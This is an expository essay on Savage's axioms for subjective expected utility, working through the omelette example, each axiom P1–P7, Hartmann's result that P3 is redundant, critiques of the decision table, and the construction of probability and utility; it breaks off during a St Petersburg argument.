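# Savage's axioms and the case for modelling agents as expected-utility maximisers

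## Acts, states and consequences: what Savage set out to show

Subjective expected utility is a theory of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, an agent (usually a person, though a family or a company can count as one) has a probability for each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, for each thing that might happen to it. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He stated seven axioms about preference without referring to probability or utility, and proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy them all chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

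The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people maximise expected utility about two centuries before Savage's proof. He imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but the pauper might reasonably sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli concluded that a sum of money differs from its worth to its owner, and he postulated that people maximise the average worth. Later critics objected that he gave no reason for considering only the average, since a person might also care how widely the possible results spread or whether the spread is lopsided. In the twentieth century several people, including Savage, tried to derive expected-utility maximisation from simpler assumptions about preference.

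### The omelette

Savage gives the example of a cook who takes over making an omelette after someone else has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, still unbroken, must be used in the omelette or wasted, and it may be rotten. The cook has three options, and the result of each depends on whether the egg is good.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
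| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states. A state is a complete description of how the world might be, in everything that matters to the choice, and exactly one state is true. The egg's weight and colour don't affect the cook's decision, so two states are enough. A set of states is an event. If a dozen eggs were in doubt, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states, one for each combination of good and rotten eggs, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain twelve of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also describes states as outside the decision-maker's control. The table relies on this condition, which holds because the egg is already good or rotten whatever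 the cook does.

Each cell contains a consequence, which is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect the agent cares about. This is why the dirty saucer is included. Savage allowed consequences to involve money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of other people or the will of God, so the theory can describe altruistic agents as well as selfish ones.

Each row is an act, which Savage defines as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Two acts with the same consequence in every state are therefore the same act. Breaking the egg with the left hand instead of the right is a different act only if the cook cares which hand he uses.

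Savage answers the objection that a cook may not know what his acts lead to by enlarging the set of states. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, there are four states, because the egg has two possible conditions and the culinary question has two possible answers. One decision may also lead to another, since a cook with a ruined omelette still has to find breakfast. Enlarging the set of acts deals with this by treating a whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", as a single act, chosen once.

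Pushed to the limit, this means a person makes a single decision in his life, a choice among complete policies for the rest of it. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought it beyond human powers even for planning a picnic or playing a game of chess. In practice one applies the theory to a small world, a problem cut down until somebody can write out the table. Savage could offer no general rule for cutting a problem down and said it was a matter of judgement and experience. This is quite a large concession, because the theorem applies only once somebody has supplied the states, acts and consequences.

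The remaining basic term is preference, which holds between acts. Loosely, a person prefers act *f* to act *g* if he would choose *f* when only those two were available. Savage wanted to identify preferences from decisions and distrusted answers to introspective questions. He admitted that this makes indifference awkward, because a person who is indifferent between two acts will still choose one of them. One test is to add a tiny bonus to either act and see whether the person always chooses the act with the bonus, but the tester must already know what this person counts as a bonus.

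Having more than two acts also creates a practical problem. Suppose a hot man is offered a swim, a shower or a glass of beer, and he takes the swim. An experimenter can't then learn how he originally ranked the shower against the beer, because having the swim may change his choice between them. W. Allen Wallis, the chairman of Savage's department, proposed that the man rank all three before the experimenter draws two at random. The man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher, so he has good reason to rank them honestly.

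To use invented numbers, suppose that the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9 and that his utilities run from 0 for no omelette to 100 for a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash.

| Act | Good (0.9) | Rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Break it into a saucer | 95 | 75 | 93 |
| Throw it away | 70 | 80 | 71 |

For the saucer the sum is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93. A cook with these numbers who maximises expected utility uses the saucer, though the sum for the bowl is only slightly lower.

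### From choices back to numbers

That calculation derived a choice from given probabilities and utilities. Savage wanted to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, and the omelette shows why this is hard. A cook who breaks the egg straight into the bowl may be almost certain that it is good, or he may just hate washing up. With the utilities above, the saucer is the best act for any probability between 1/6 and 15/16, so we learn very little about his beliefs from seeing him choose it. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that preferences among these three acts cannot determine the probabilities and utilities. For that, the agent needs preferences over a much richer set of acts, including many that no cook could actually perform.

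An agent's choices reflect both beliefs and tastes, so an observer cannot observe either one separately. According to Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, the earlier theorists separated the two by assuming something about one to measure the other.

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently treated probability as a person's degree of belief and measured it by the bets that person would accept. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the method to the way two greedy children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens. Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If John's probability for the event is one quarter, $25 is the only price at which he need not worry about Patrick's decision.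 If he names $10, he may have to sell a ticket he values at $25 for $10, and if he names $40, he may have to buy it for $40. The price therefore reveals John's belief, provided that each dollar matters to him as much as the last one did. This is roughly true only when the stakes are small, as the example of Bernoulli's pauper shows. Savage had the same reservation about de Finetti's bets. He was more generous to Ramsey, who had already defined utility through behaviour and whose essays he thought close in spirit to the first chapters of his own book. Savage's approach therefore differs less from Ramsey's than short histories suggest.

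John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, measured an agent's tastes by its choices among lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose the cook is indifferent between a five-egg omelette for certain and an 80% chance of a six-egg omelette, with no omelette otherwise. If no omelette has utility 0 and a six-egg omelette has utility 100, the five-egg omelette must have utility 80, which is the figure in the table. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences among lotteries have such a utility function whenever they obey a short list of axioms.

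The method requires known probabilities, however, and no one is told the probability that an egg is rotten. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, illustrate the difference with gambling. A roulette player chooses among probability distributions, while someone at a horse race bets on outcomes that need not have known probabilities. Most decisions outside a casino are more like betting on a horse race.

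Savage took his view of probability mainly from de Finetti, and he described his treatment of utility as virtually copied from von Neumann and Morgenstern. What he added was a way to get both at once, from preferences among acts, with neither odds nor utilities supplied beforehand. Write *f*(*s*) for the consequence of act *f* in state *s*. If the agent's preferences obey the axioms, there is a probability *P* and a utility *u* such that the agent finds *f* at least as preferred as *g* exactly when

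$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

(With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) The probability is unique, and so is the utility, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. This is a representation theorem, meaning it shows that preferences that obey certain axioms can be described by a certain formula. The agent need not be aware of the formula. Blume and Easley remark that the idea that people literally run a utility-maximising algorithm is a straw man favoured by the theory's critics.

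As a statistician, Savage had his own reasons to want this. Most of his colleagues held that only repeatable events, such as the toss of a coin, have probabilities. On their view it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that France will become a monarchy within ten years, or that this particular egg is rotten, so one can't work out which act has the best prospects when the outcome depends on such things. Savage's probabilities measure one person's confidence, so they apply to single events as well. The drawback is that two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities.

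### Description, advice and prediction

People put the theorem to three different uses, and the evidence that would support one of them may be worthless for another.

One use of the axioms is to describe how people choose. Savage granted that they could serve as an empirical theory, though a "crude and shallow" one, useful in limited domains and often wrong. By the time Shafer published *Savage Revisited* (1986), three decades of experiments had shown that people often violate the axioms.

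Another use is to say how a rational agent ought to choose. Savage wanted the axioms chiefly for this, to check his own decisions for consistency. He compared them to logic, which helps people catch contradictions even though nobody believes everything that follows from his beliefs (anyone who did would know the ten-thousandth digit of pi). As Formenti observes, anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if he held a single well-defined belief, whatever his philosophical leanings. But this applies only to people who accept them, and Savage admitted that he did not see how to refute someone who makes no mistakes in logic but violates the axioms because they offend his taste. Shafer argues that Savage's normative argument itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He rejects the common view that experiments are irrelevant here because people's mistakes in arithmetic don't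 discredit arithmetic.

The theorem can also help predict what an unfamiliar agent will do. Savage noted that economists apply such theories to families, corporations and nations, and that the theories may even fit these groups better than they fit individual people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Blume and Easley cite with approval, calls this kind of prediction the intentional stance, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and work out from them what it will do. The alternative is the design stance, in which we predict what a system will do from how it is built. Dennett considers the intentional stance useful when we have reason to suppose that the system is well designed.

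The axioms need the most support when they are used for prediction. Someone who wants to describe shoppers can check purchase records to see how often the axioms fail. No such records exist for an agent that nobody has yet observed, so there must be some general reason to expect it to obey the axioms. An argument that it *ought* to obey them does not provide one. Blume and Easley accuse economics textbooks of making this mistake by justifying an assumption about how consumers do behave with an argument that consumers who behaved otherwise would be foolish. They are more sympathetic to the claim that traders with incoherent beliefs tend to lose their money and leave the market, because it is a factual claim that market data could support or refute.

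Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey his axioms, it chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. Nobody disputes this, but people do dispute what reason there is to think that a given agent satisfies the axioms. One answer is that an agent that violates them is open to exploitation, so a capable agent would notice its losses and stop violating them. The other is that natural selection, or competition that works like it, eliminates agents that violate the axioms.

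## Savage's seven axioms and what each assumes

All seven axioms concern preference between acts. $f \succsim g$ means that the agent finds act $f$ at least as good as act $g$, $f \succ g$ means that it prefers $f$, and $f \sim g$ means that it is indifferent. For an event $E$, the act $f_E h$ has the same consequences as $f$ on $E$ and as $h$ everywhere else. A consequence $x$ also stands for the constant act that yields $x$ in every state, so a preference between two consequences is a preference between two constant acts.

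### From P1 to P7

P1 is ordering. Preferences are complete, so that of any two acts at least one is at least as preferred as the other, and they are transitive:

$$f \succsim g \ \text{ or } \ g \succsim f; \qquad \text{if } f \succsim g \text{ and } g \succsim h, \text{ then } f \succsim h.$$

Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music, and isn't indifferent between them either, violates completeness. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, describe an agent that violates transitivity because it wants to avoid a disaster but ignores any difference in probability of 75 percentage points or less. It is therefore indifferent between certain disaster and a 50% chance of disaster, and between a 50% chance and no chance, yet it prefers no chance to certain disaster. Savage defended P1 mainly by reporting that a cycle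 in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as a contradiction in his beliefs.

He introduced the idea behind P2 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. It refers to what the businessman would do if he *knew* something, however, and knowledge is not one of the theory's basic terms. P2 replaces it with a condition on acts that agree outside an event. For all acts *f*, *g*, *h* and *k*,

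$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f_E k \succsim g_E k.$$

Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences outside an event *E*, an agent's preference between them does not depend on what those consequences are. An agent that judges every act by its worst possible consequence breaks P2. Suppose one bet pays $5 if a coin lands heads and another pays $10. If both pay nothing on tails, their worst consequences are equal and the agent is indifferent. If both pay $20 on tails, the worst consequences are $5 and $10, and the agent prefers the second bet. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which many thoughtful people also break P2.

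P2 lets us define preference conditional on an event *E*. We write $f \succsim_E g$ when $f_E h \succsim g_E h$, and by P2 it doesn't matter which *h* we use. *E* is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given *E*. For someone certain that a coin won't land on its edge, landing on its edge is a null event.

According to P3, a better prize is better on any event that is not null:

$$\text{if } E \text{ is not null, then } x \succsim_E y \text{ if and only if } x \succsim y.$$

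Savage's example is a person who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the suit, but he would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are consequences, he breaks P3. Savage replied that the real consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a brand-new racket while everyone else swims, rather than the possessions themselves. Learning where the picnic is does not change how the person ranks those experiences.

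P4 lets an observer infer beliefs from bets. If an agent would rather win a prize on event *A* than on event *B*, it would also rather win any other prize on *A*. For consequences with $x \succ y$ and $x' \succ y'$,

$$x_A y \succsim x_B y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x'_A y' \succsim x'_B y'.$$

Suppose a man thinks that rain has probability 0.4, and that an umbrella is worth three times as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. He bets on dry weather when the prize is $10, but on rain when the prize is an umbrella. He can still satisfy P3 if, whatever the weather, he prefers $10 to the umbrella and the umbrella to nothing. But he breaks P4, and an observer who saw only his bet for the umbrella would wrongly conclude that he thought rain more likely than dry weather.

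P5 is that the agent prefers something to something:

$$x \succ y \ \text{ for some consequences } x \text{ and } y.$$

Only an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes violates P5. Savage thought such a person imaginable but uninteresting. Without P5, every event could be null, in which case preferences would contain no information about beliefs.

P6 is that the agent can divide the states finely enough. Suppose $f \succ g$, and take any consequence *x*, however good or bad. Then there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ such that putting *x* on any one of them leaves the preference unchanged:

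$$x_{E_i} f \succ g \quad\text{and}\quad f \succ x_{E_i} g \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

The cook with the sixth egg violates P6. He prefers the saucer, with expected utility 93, to throwing the egg away, with 71. If we replace the saucer's consequence in the good state with no omelette at all, its expected utility falls to 7.5 and his preference reverses. There are only two states, so he can't divide them more finely. The usual remedy is to include an unlimited series of coin tosses in the description of each state, which divides "the egg is good" into events as improbable as P6 requires. This doesn't help a person for whom any chance of death, however small, outweighs any amount of money. He prefers a dollar to nothing, but every finite division of the states contains at least one event he considers possible, and if taking the dollar would mean death in that event, his preference reverses.

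P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If the agent finds *f* at least as preferred as each single consequence that *g* could yield, then it finds *f* at least as preferred as *g*, and the same is true in the other direction:

$$\text{if } f \succsim_E g(s) \text{ for every } s \in E, \text{ then } f \succsim_E g; \qquad \text{if } g(s) \succsim_E f \text{ for every } s \in E, \text{ then } g \succsim_E f.$$

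Harju and colleagues adapt an example of Savage's in which an agent breaks P7. Imagine a lottery that draws a positive whole number without favouring any of them, so that each has probability zero (Savage's theory permits this). Act *g* pays *n* dollars if the number is *n*. Act *f* does the same for even numbers but pays $2 for odd ones. The agent judges an act by the probability that its payment is larger than any limit one could name in advance. This is 1 for *g*, one half for *f* and 0 for any fixed sum. The agent therefore prefers *f* to every sum that *g* could possibly pay, and still prefers *g* to *f*. (The full example includes a further term so that the agent satisfies the other axioms.)

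### Why P3 follows from the rest

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six axioms. Economists and statisticians had taught all seven for more than sixty years without noticing this. Hartmann's note misstated P5 and P6, and Frahm and Hartmann (2023) corrected them in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*. The result still holds because it depends on neither axiom.

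The picnic helps to explain why. The picnicker prefers the mixed act "a suit if there is water, a racket if there isn't" to having the suit in every state, because the two differ only where there is no water, and there he prefers the racket. But he also likes the suit at least as much as either prize the mixed act could yield. By P7, he must then like the suit at least as much as the mixed act, which contradicts his first preference. The same reasoning excludes an agent that is indifferent between two prizes overall but prefers one of them on some event.

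The other axioms rule out the remaining way to break P3, in which an agent prefers the suit to the racket overall but doesn't care which it has on some non-null event *E*. For this agent, winning the suit on *E* and the racket otherwise is no better than having the racket whatever happens, which is the same as a bet on an impossible event. By P4, the same holds for every other pair of prizes, so the agent doesn't care which prize it has on *E*. P7 extends this from single prizes to all acts. Nothing that happens on *E* then affects the agent's preferences, so *E* is null, which contradicts the assumption that it isn't.

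Harju and colleagues showed that none of the other six axioms is redundant by constructing, for each one, preferences that violate it and satisfy all the rest. P3 is still necessary in the common textbook version, which omits P7 and considers only acts with finitely many consequences. Hartmann's proof shortens Savage's list without making the theory any less demanding. The picnicker can't satisfy the remaining six axioms either, because he breaks P7.

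### Rationality and mathematics

Some of the axioms are plausible requirements of rationality, while others are included mainly because the proof needs them. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, call P1 to P5 intuitive and P6 technical. Every expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others satisfies P1 to P5, but many, including the cook, violate P6.

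Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, reports two other ways of separating the structural axioms from the principles of rationality. Patrick Suppes counted P5 and P6 as structural because each asserts that something exists (a pair of consequences in P5, a division of the states in P6). James Joyce added completeness and the assumption that every function from states to consequences is an act. Bradley thinks that only transitivity and P2 are clearly meant as principles of rational preference. In his view, P4 concerns how preferences should fit with beliefs, and P3 is a rule about how to describe consequences.

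P7 is harder to classify. It looks technical because it was added to handle acts with infinitely many possible consequences. But it also rules out preferring an act to something at least as good as everything the act could yield, and Hartmann's result uses it to derive P3. Since P7 excludes the picnicker's preferences, I would not call it a harmless mathematical assumption.

It matters which axioms are structural because nobody is irrational for facing a world with finitely many states, or for having no opinion about two remote possibilities. An argument that rational agents are consistent could support transitivity and perhaps P2, but not P6, and completeness would need a separate argument.

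Abdellaoui and Wakker avoid part of this problem by replacing P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out any infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely, non-null events. The second, solvability, requires that if improving an act on some event would lift it from below a rival act to above it, then improving it on some part of that event makes the agent indifferent between the two acts. Their theorem covers some worlds with a finite number of equally likely states, which Savage's does not. It still does not cover the cook's table, where the only two states have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

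### What the table takes for granted

Drawing up the table of states, acts and consequences already involves four assumptions, before any axiom applies.

The lists of states and consequences are fixed in advance. The cook already knows that saucers exist and that eggs go bad. Bradley points out that real decision-makers may be unable to list their options, the circumstances that matter or the consequences of each option. Even when they can, they could draw up many different tables for the same decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should include the chance of rain and leave out dust storms on Mars, but a longer list takes more time and effort, and how long it should be depends on what is at stake.

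The act also has no effect on which state is true. This holds for the cook's egg, but it is less reasonable for someone buying health insurance who uses "good health" and "poor health" as the states. A person with insurance may take less care of himself, so buying the policy can change the probability of illness. Bradley's remedy is to define the states as the genetic, environmental and historical factors that determine how a person's health would respond to having insurance. He admits that these factors can be very difficult to identify.

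Every function from states to consequences counts as an act, however absurd. Bradley, following the philosopher John Broome, calls this the rectangular field assumption. The omelette table has two states and six different consequences, so there are 6² = 36 acts, of which the cook can perform three. One of the others yields a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys five good eggs if it is fresh. P1 requires the cook to compare this act with all the others. He must also have preferences about constant acts, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is fresh or rotten.

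The remaining assumption is that a consequence has the same value in every state. Bradley observes that money may be worth more to a sick person, because he has to pay for services he now needs, or less, because he enjoys it less. Savage's remedy, as with the picnic, is to describe the consequence in more detail, for instance as "a reduced income and poor health". But then there must also be an act that yields poor health in a state where the person is healthy, and the agent has to rank more of these impossible acts as the consequences become more specific.

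The game theorist Robert Aumann made an objection of this kind in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that a consequence is ultimately an experience, and that the impossible acts are like construction lines in geometry, which are useful but not part of the finished figure. Bradley finds neither reply convincing. The value of even an experience depends on the state, he argues, because he would usually rather be amused than saddened, but not if a close friend has just died. The impossible acts would require the buyer of a life insurance policy to consider being "paid and dead" in states where he is alive. He would also need to have the same preference between "paid and alive" and "paid and dead" in both kinds of state, those where he is alive and those where he is dead, and Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require this.

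P3 and P4 do not establish that values are the same in every state. Suppose we describe the cook as thinking that the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten, and multiply all his utilities by 1.8 in the good state and by 0.2 in the rotten state. The expected utility of the saucer is still 0.5 × 171 + 0.5 × 15 = 93, and those of the other two acts are also unchanged. Bradley gives the general version of this construction. An agent's preferences fit both descriptions equally well, so the probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if we choose utilities that don't vary with the state.

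Together, the assumptions describe a single agent who chooses once, in a world that does not respond to the choice. Other people can appear in the decision table only as part of the state, just as the weather does. This is adequate for a stranger whose behaviour has nothing to do with the agent's choice, but not for a rival who observes or predicts it.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage illustrated the limits of his theory with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory formalises the first, and people can follow it only in a small world such as the cook's. In a grand world, the descriptions of states and consequences include everything the agent cares about.

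Small worlds pose a difficulty because their consequences are really acts in a larger world, with uncertain results that the small world leaves out. For example, "owning a bathing suit" is a final outcome if we don't ask where the picnic is. Once we do, it leads to a swim in some states and a dry afternoon in others.

Savage worried that a small world might satisfy all the axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. The man with the umbrella, for example, broke P4 because his bets for money didn't match his bets for the umbrella. In a small world where the umbrella is the only prize, that mismatch can't appear. His bets there would give rain a weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and dry weather a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so an observer would calculate that he thinks rain has probability 2/3, when he thinks it has probability 0.4. Savage considered it unlikely that anyone would be misled in this way,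 but he could not find a practical test to exclude it.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that later economists forgot Savage's restriction to small worlds. He compares them to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for the whole surface of the earth because it works for a field. In his account, Savage required a small world because his axioms are only about consistency, which is not the only thing that matters. Physicists, for example, use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two are inconsistent where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Consistency is a reasonable aim for someone who can work out in advance what she would think after any news she might receive. It is much less useful in cases like the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which forced people to think about possibilities whose implications they had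 never explored.

### Preferences that are made, and states that nobody noticed

Shafer's more basic objection is that people do not have the preferences in Savage's table until somebody asks for them. They construct their preferences, their probabilities and the small world while they analyse the problem. P1, by contrast, describes an order that already exists. In Shafer's view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be good for an insurance company with thousands of similar policies, but it is probably weaker for someone deciding whether to emigrate. Shafer holds that other kinds of argument are sometimes more convincing.

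This makes completeness look like a stronger assumption. A person who has to compare all 36 of the cook's acts will give some answers that reflect what he believes and wants and others that he has made up. Nothing in the axioms separates the two. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that an account of rational belief should distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones.

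An agent may also be unaware of some states. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, gives the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner never thinks of a tsunami, his list of states is not exhaustive. If he thinks of a tsunami but not of its direction, his list is too coarse. He may likewise overlook some consequences or lump several together.

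Dietrich gives the agent a separate table for each context, with its own states, consequences and preferences. He states six axioms under which the agent maximises expected utility in every context. The axioms also restrict how its utilities and probabilities change when its awareness changes. The utilities of consequences that appear in both the old and new tables may change only in their zero and unit, and the probabilities of events that appear in both must keep their proportions. His theorem also requires that enough probabilities never change. Suppose the planner at first gives an earthquake probability 0.1 and a quiet future 0.9. If he then notices the possibility of a tsunami and gives it 0.02, the other two probabilities become 0.098 and 0.882, still in the ratio of one to nine. When awareness never changes, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's.

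This is a real generalisation, but the proportions do not determine how much probability the planner should give the tsunami, and neither do all the preferences he had before he thought of it.

### The defenders' answer

Defenders of the axioms can accept much of this, including Shafer's claim that people construct their preferences. Savage did not claim that people start with finished preferences, and when he found a cycle among his own, he reversed one of them. Binmore cites a summary of Savage's views by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a person makes snap judgements, checks them for consistency and revises some of them until they are all consistent. On this view, the axioms are useful because they help people construct their preferences well.

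Bradley defends the theory more narrowly, as essentially correct for an agent that has reached a judgement on everything relevant to its decision and has thought through what those judgements imply. For an agent that hasn't, he considers the theory inapplicable rather than false. Binmore likewise does not object to using it as a modelling tool and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in all situations.

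These replies work best when the theory is used for advice, because a person who wants advice can help draw up the table and can correct his answers when they conflict. Someone trying to predict an unfamiliar agent can't count on this help. As Bradley notes, we can observe which option an agent takes, but not which consequences it expected from that option in each state. For example, a picnicker who buys a racket may never have considered that there could be water.

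## How the axioms produce a probability and a utility

Savage's proof constructs the probability first and then the utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker gave a shorter proof that makes it clearer how each number comes from a preference.

### From bets to an order of likelihood

Suppose we ask the cook whether he would rather win $10 if the sixth egg is good or $10 if a coin lands heads. If he chooses the egg, he thinks a good egg more likely than heads. In general, an agent considers event *A* at least as likely as event *B* when, for consequences $x \succ y$,

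$$x_A y \succsim x_B y.$$

P5 guarantees at least one pair of consequences to bet with, and P4 ensures that it doesn't matter which pair we use. P1 makes the ordering of events by likelihood complete and transitive.

P2 makes likelihoods add up in the way that probabilities do. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race between three horses. Someone who would rather bet on horse A than on horse B must also prefer a bet on "A or C" to a bet on "B or C", because the two larger bets pay the same if C wins. For any event *C* that overlaps with neither *A* nor *B*, the rule is

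$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad A \cup C \succsim B \cup C.$$

Since no event is less likely than an impossible one, the agent's bets now order events much as a probability would, but they do not yet assign each event a number.

### Why five horses can defeat the proof

It is tempting to think that such an order must come from some probability. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets* (1959) that it need not, even with only five states. Suppose that a gambler makes these judgements about a race between five horses:

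- A or C is more likely to win than D.
- A or D is more likely to win than B or C.
- C or D is more likely to win than A or E.
- B or E is more likely to win than A, C or D.

If the horses had probabilities *a* to *e*, each judgement would be an inequality, and we could add the four together. The likelier sides and the less likely sides both sum to 2*a* + *b* + 2*c* + 2*d* + *e*. This sum would have to be greater than itself, so no probability fits these judgements.

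The gambler can still obey every rule given so far. Suppose horses A to E have weights of 20, 38, 30, 49 and 58, and all sets of horses are ordered by total weight. This ordering gives the first three judgements but reverses the last, because it makes A, C and D together (99) likelier than B and E (96). No other set weighs between 96 and 99, so the gambler can swap these two sets in the ordering without creating a cycle. The swap doesn't break P2 either, because the two sets share no horse and together include all five, so no horse can be added to both or removed from both.

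If the only consequences are winning a prize and not winning it, this gambler satisfies every axiom except P6 but does not maximise expected utility. P6 therefore restricts preferences and is not just a mathematical convenience. Abdellaoui and Wakker note that without such an axiom, excluding preferences like the gambler's may require infinitely many further conditions.

Even when a probability fits the preferences in a small table, many others usually fit as well. The cook's bets on his two states show only that he thinks a good egg is more likely than a rotten one, so any probability of a good egg above one half fits those bets.

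### Measuring an event with equal parts

P6 provides events that can be used to measure the probability of other events. Suppose the cook considers all sequences of heads and tails of the same length equally likely. Three tosses of a coin have eight possible sequences. He would rather bet on the egg being good than on any seven of them, but would prefer to bet on all eight, which is a sure win. His probability that the egg is good is therefore between 7/8 and 1. More tosses give a narrower range.

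| Tosses | Equally likely sequences | A good egg is likelier than | and less likely than | So its probability is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 sequences | 8 sequences | 0.875 and 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 sequences | 29 sequences | 0.875 and 0.906 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 921 sequences | 922 sequences | 0.8994 and 0.9004 |

Continuing in this way leaves a single number, 0.9. No other number fits the cook's bets, because any probability that agrees with them must assign 1/1,024 to each of the 1,024 sequences, and so must give the egg a value within the same limits.

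Abdellaoui and Wakker take a small non-null event as a unit of measurement. They cut an equally likely piece from the remaining states, then another, until what remains is less likely than the unit. P6 guarantees that each cut is possible and that the process ends. Suppose this divides the states into *n* equally likely pieces and a remainder. If an event is at least as likely as *k* pieces but less likely than *k* + 1, its probability is between *k*/(*n* + 1) and (*k* + 1)/*n*. Smaller units bring these bounds closer together. The resulting probabilities are additive because if two disjoint events are about as likely as *k* and *m* pieces, their union is about as likely as *k* + *m* pieces.

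Under Savage's full P6, an agent can also divide any event in any proportion, so an event with probability 0.3 has a part with probability 0.1. This is stronger than requiring every non-null event to have a less likely part that is also non-null. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, constructed a probability that meets only the weaker requirement. A second probability put all the events in the same order, so the order did not determine the probabilities.

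### From gambles to a utility

Once the axioms have produced probabilities, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery. Savage showed that an agent is indifferent between two acts if they give the same consequences the same probabilities, then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to find the utilities. Abdellaoui and Wakker consider this a detour and measure utility directly on acts.

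Let a good consequence *M* have a utility of 1 and a bad one *m* a utility of 0. Suppose the agent ranks a consequence *x* between them, and is indifferent between getting *x* for certain and a bet that yields *M* if an event *E* happens and *m* if it doesn't. The utility of *x* is then the probability of *E*.

The cook's choice of the saucer shows how this leads to expected utility. If the egg is good, the saucer gives him a six-egg omelette and some washing up. This has utility 95 on his scale of 0 to 100, so he is willing to exchange it for a 95% chance of a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash and a 5% chance of no omelette. Suppose he makes the exchange only in the states where the egg is good. By P2, what the act yields in the other states doesn't affect whether the exchange is acceptable, so the altered act is exactly as good as the original. He then makes a similar exchange, at 75%,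 in the states where the egg is rotten.

After both exchanges, the act can lead only to the best consequence or the worst, and the probability of the best is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.93.$$

The bowl gives the same prize with probability 0.9. Both acts are now bets on one prize, so the cook prefers the one more likely to win it. An act's expected utility is its chance of winning the prize after these exchanges.

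This calculation works only if the rate of exchange is the same for every event. It would fail if, for example, a saucer to wash were worth a 95% chance overall but only 60% when the egg is good. To prove that this can't happen, Abdellaoui and Wakker divide the states into many equally likely pieces. The axioms require the same rate on each piece, so that rate must equal the overall one. Every event is approximately a union of pieces, so the same rate applies to every event. For consequences better than *M* or worse than *m*, the proof uses more extreme reference points and rescales.

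### P7 and the limit on utility

P7 covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It also implies that utility is bounded, meaning that all utilities lie between two fixed numbers. Peter Fishburn published the proof in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), sixteen years after Savage's first edition.

A version of the St Petersburg game shows why. Suppose that utility had no upper limit. We could then choose a series of consequences, each better than the last, with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Let *f* be the act of tossing a coin until it lands heads and receiving the first consequence if this takes one toss, the second if it takes two, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds at least 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 ...), so *f* is better than any of the consequences.

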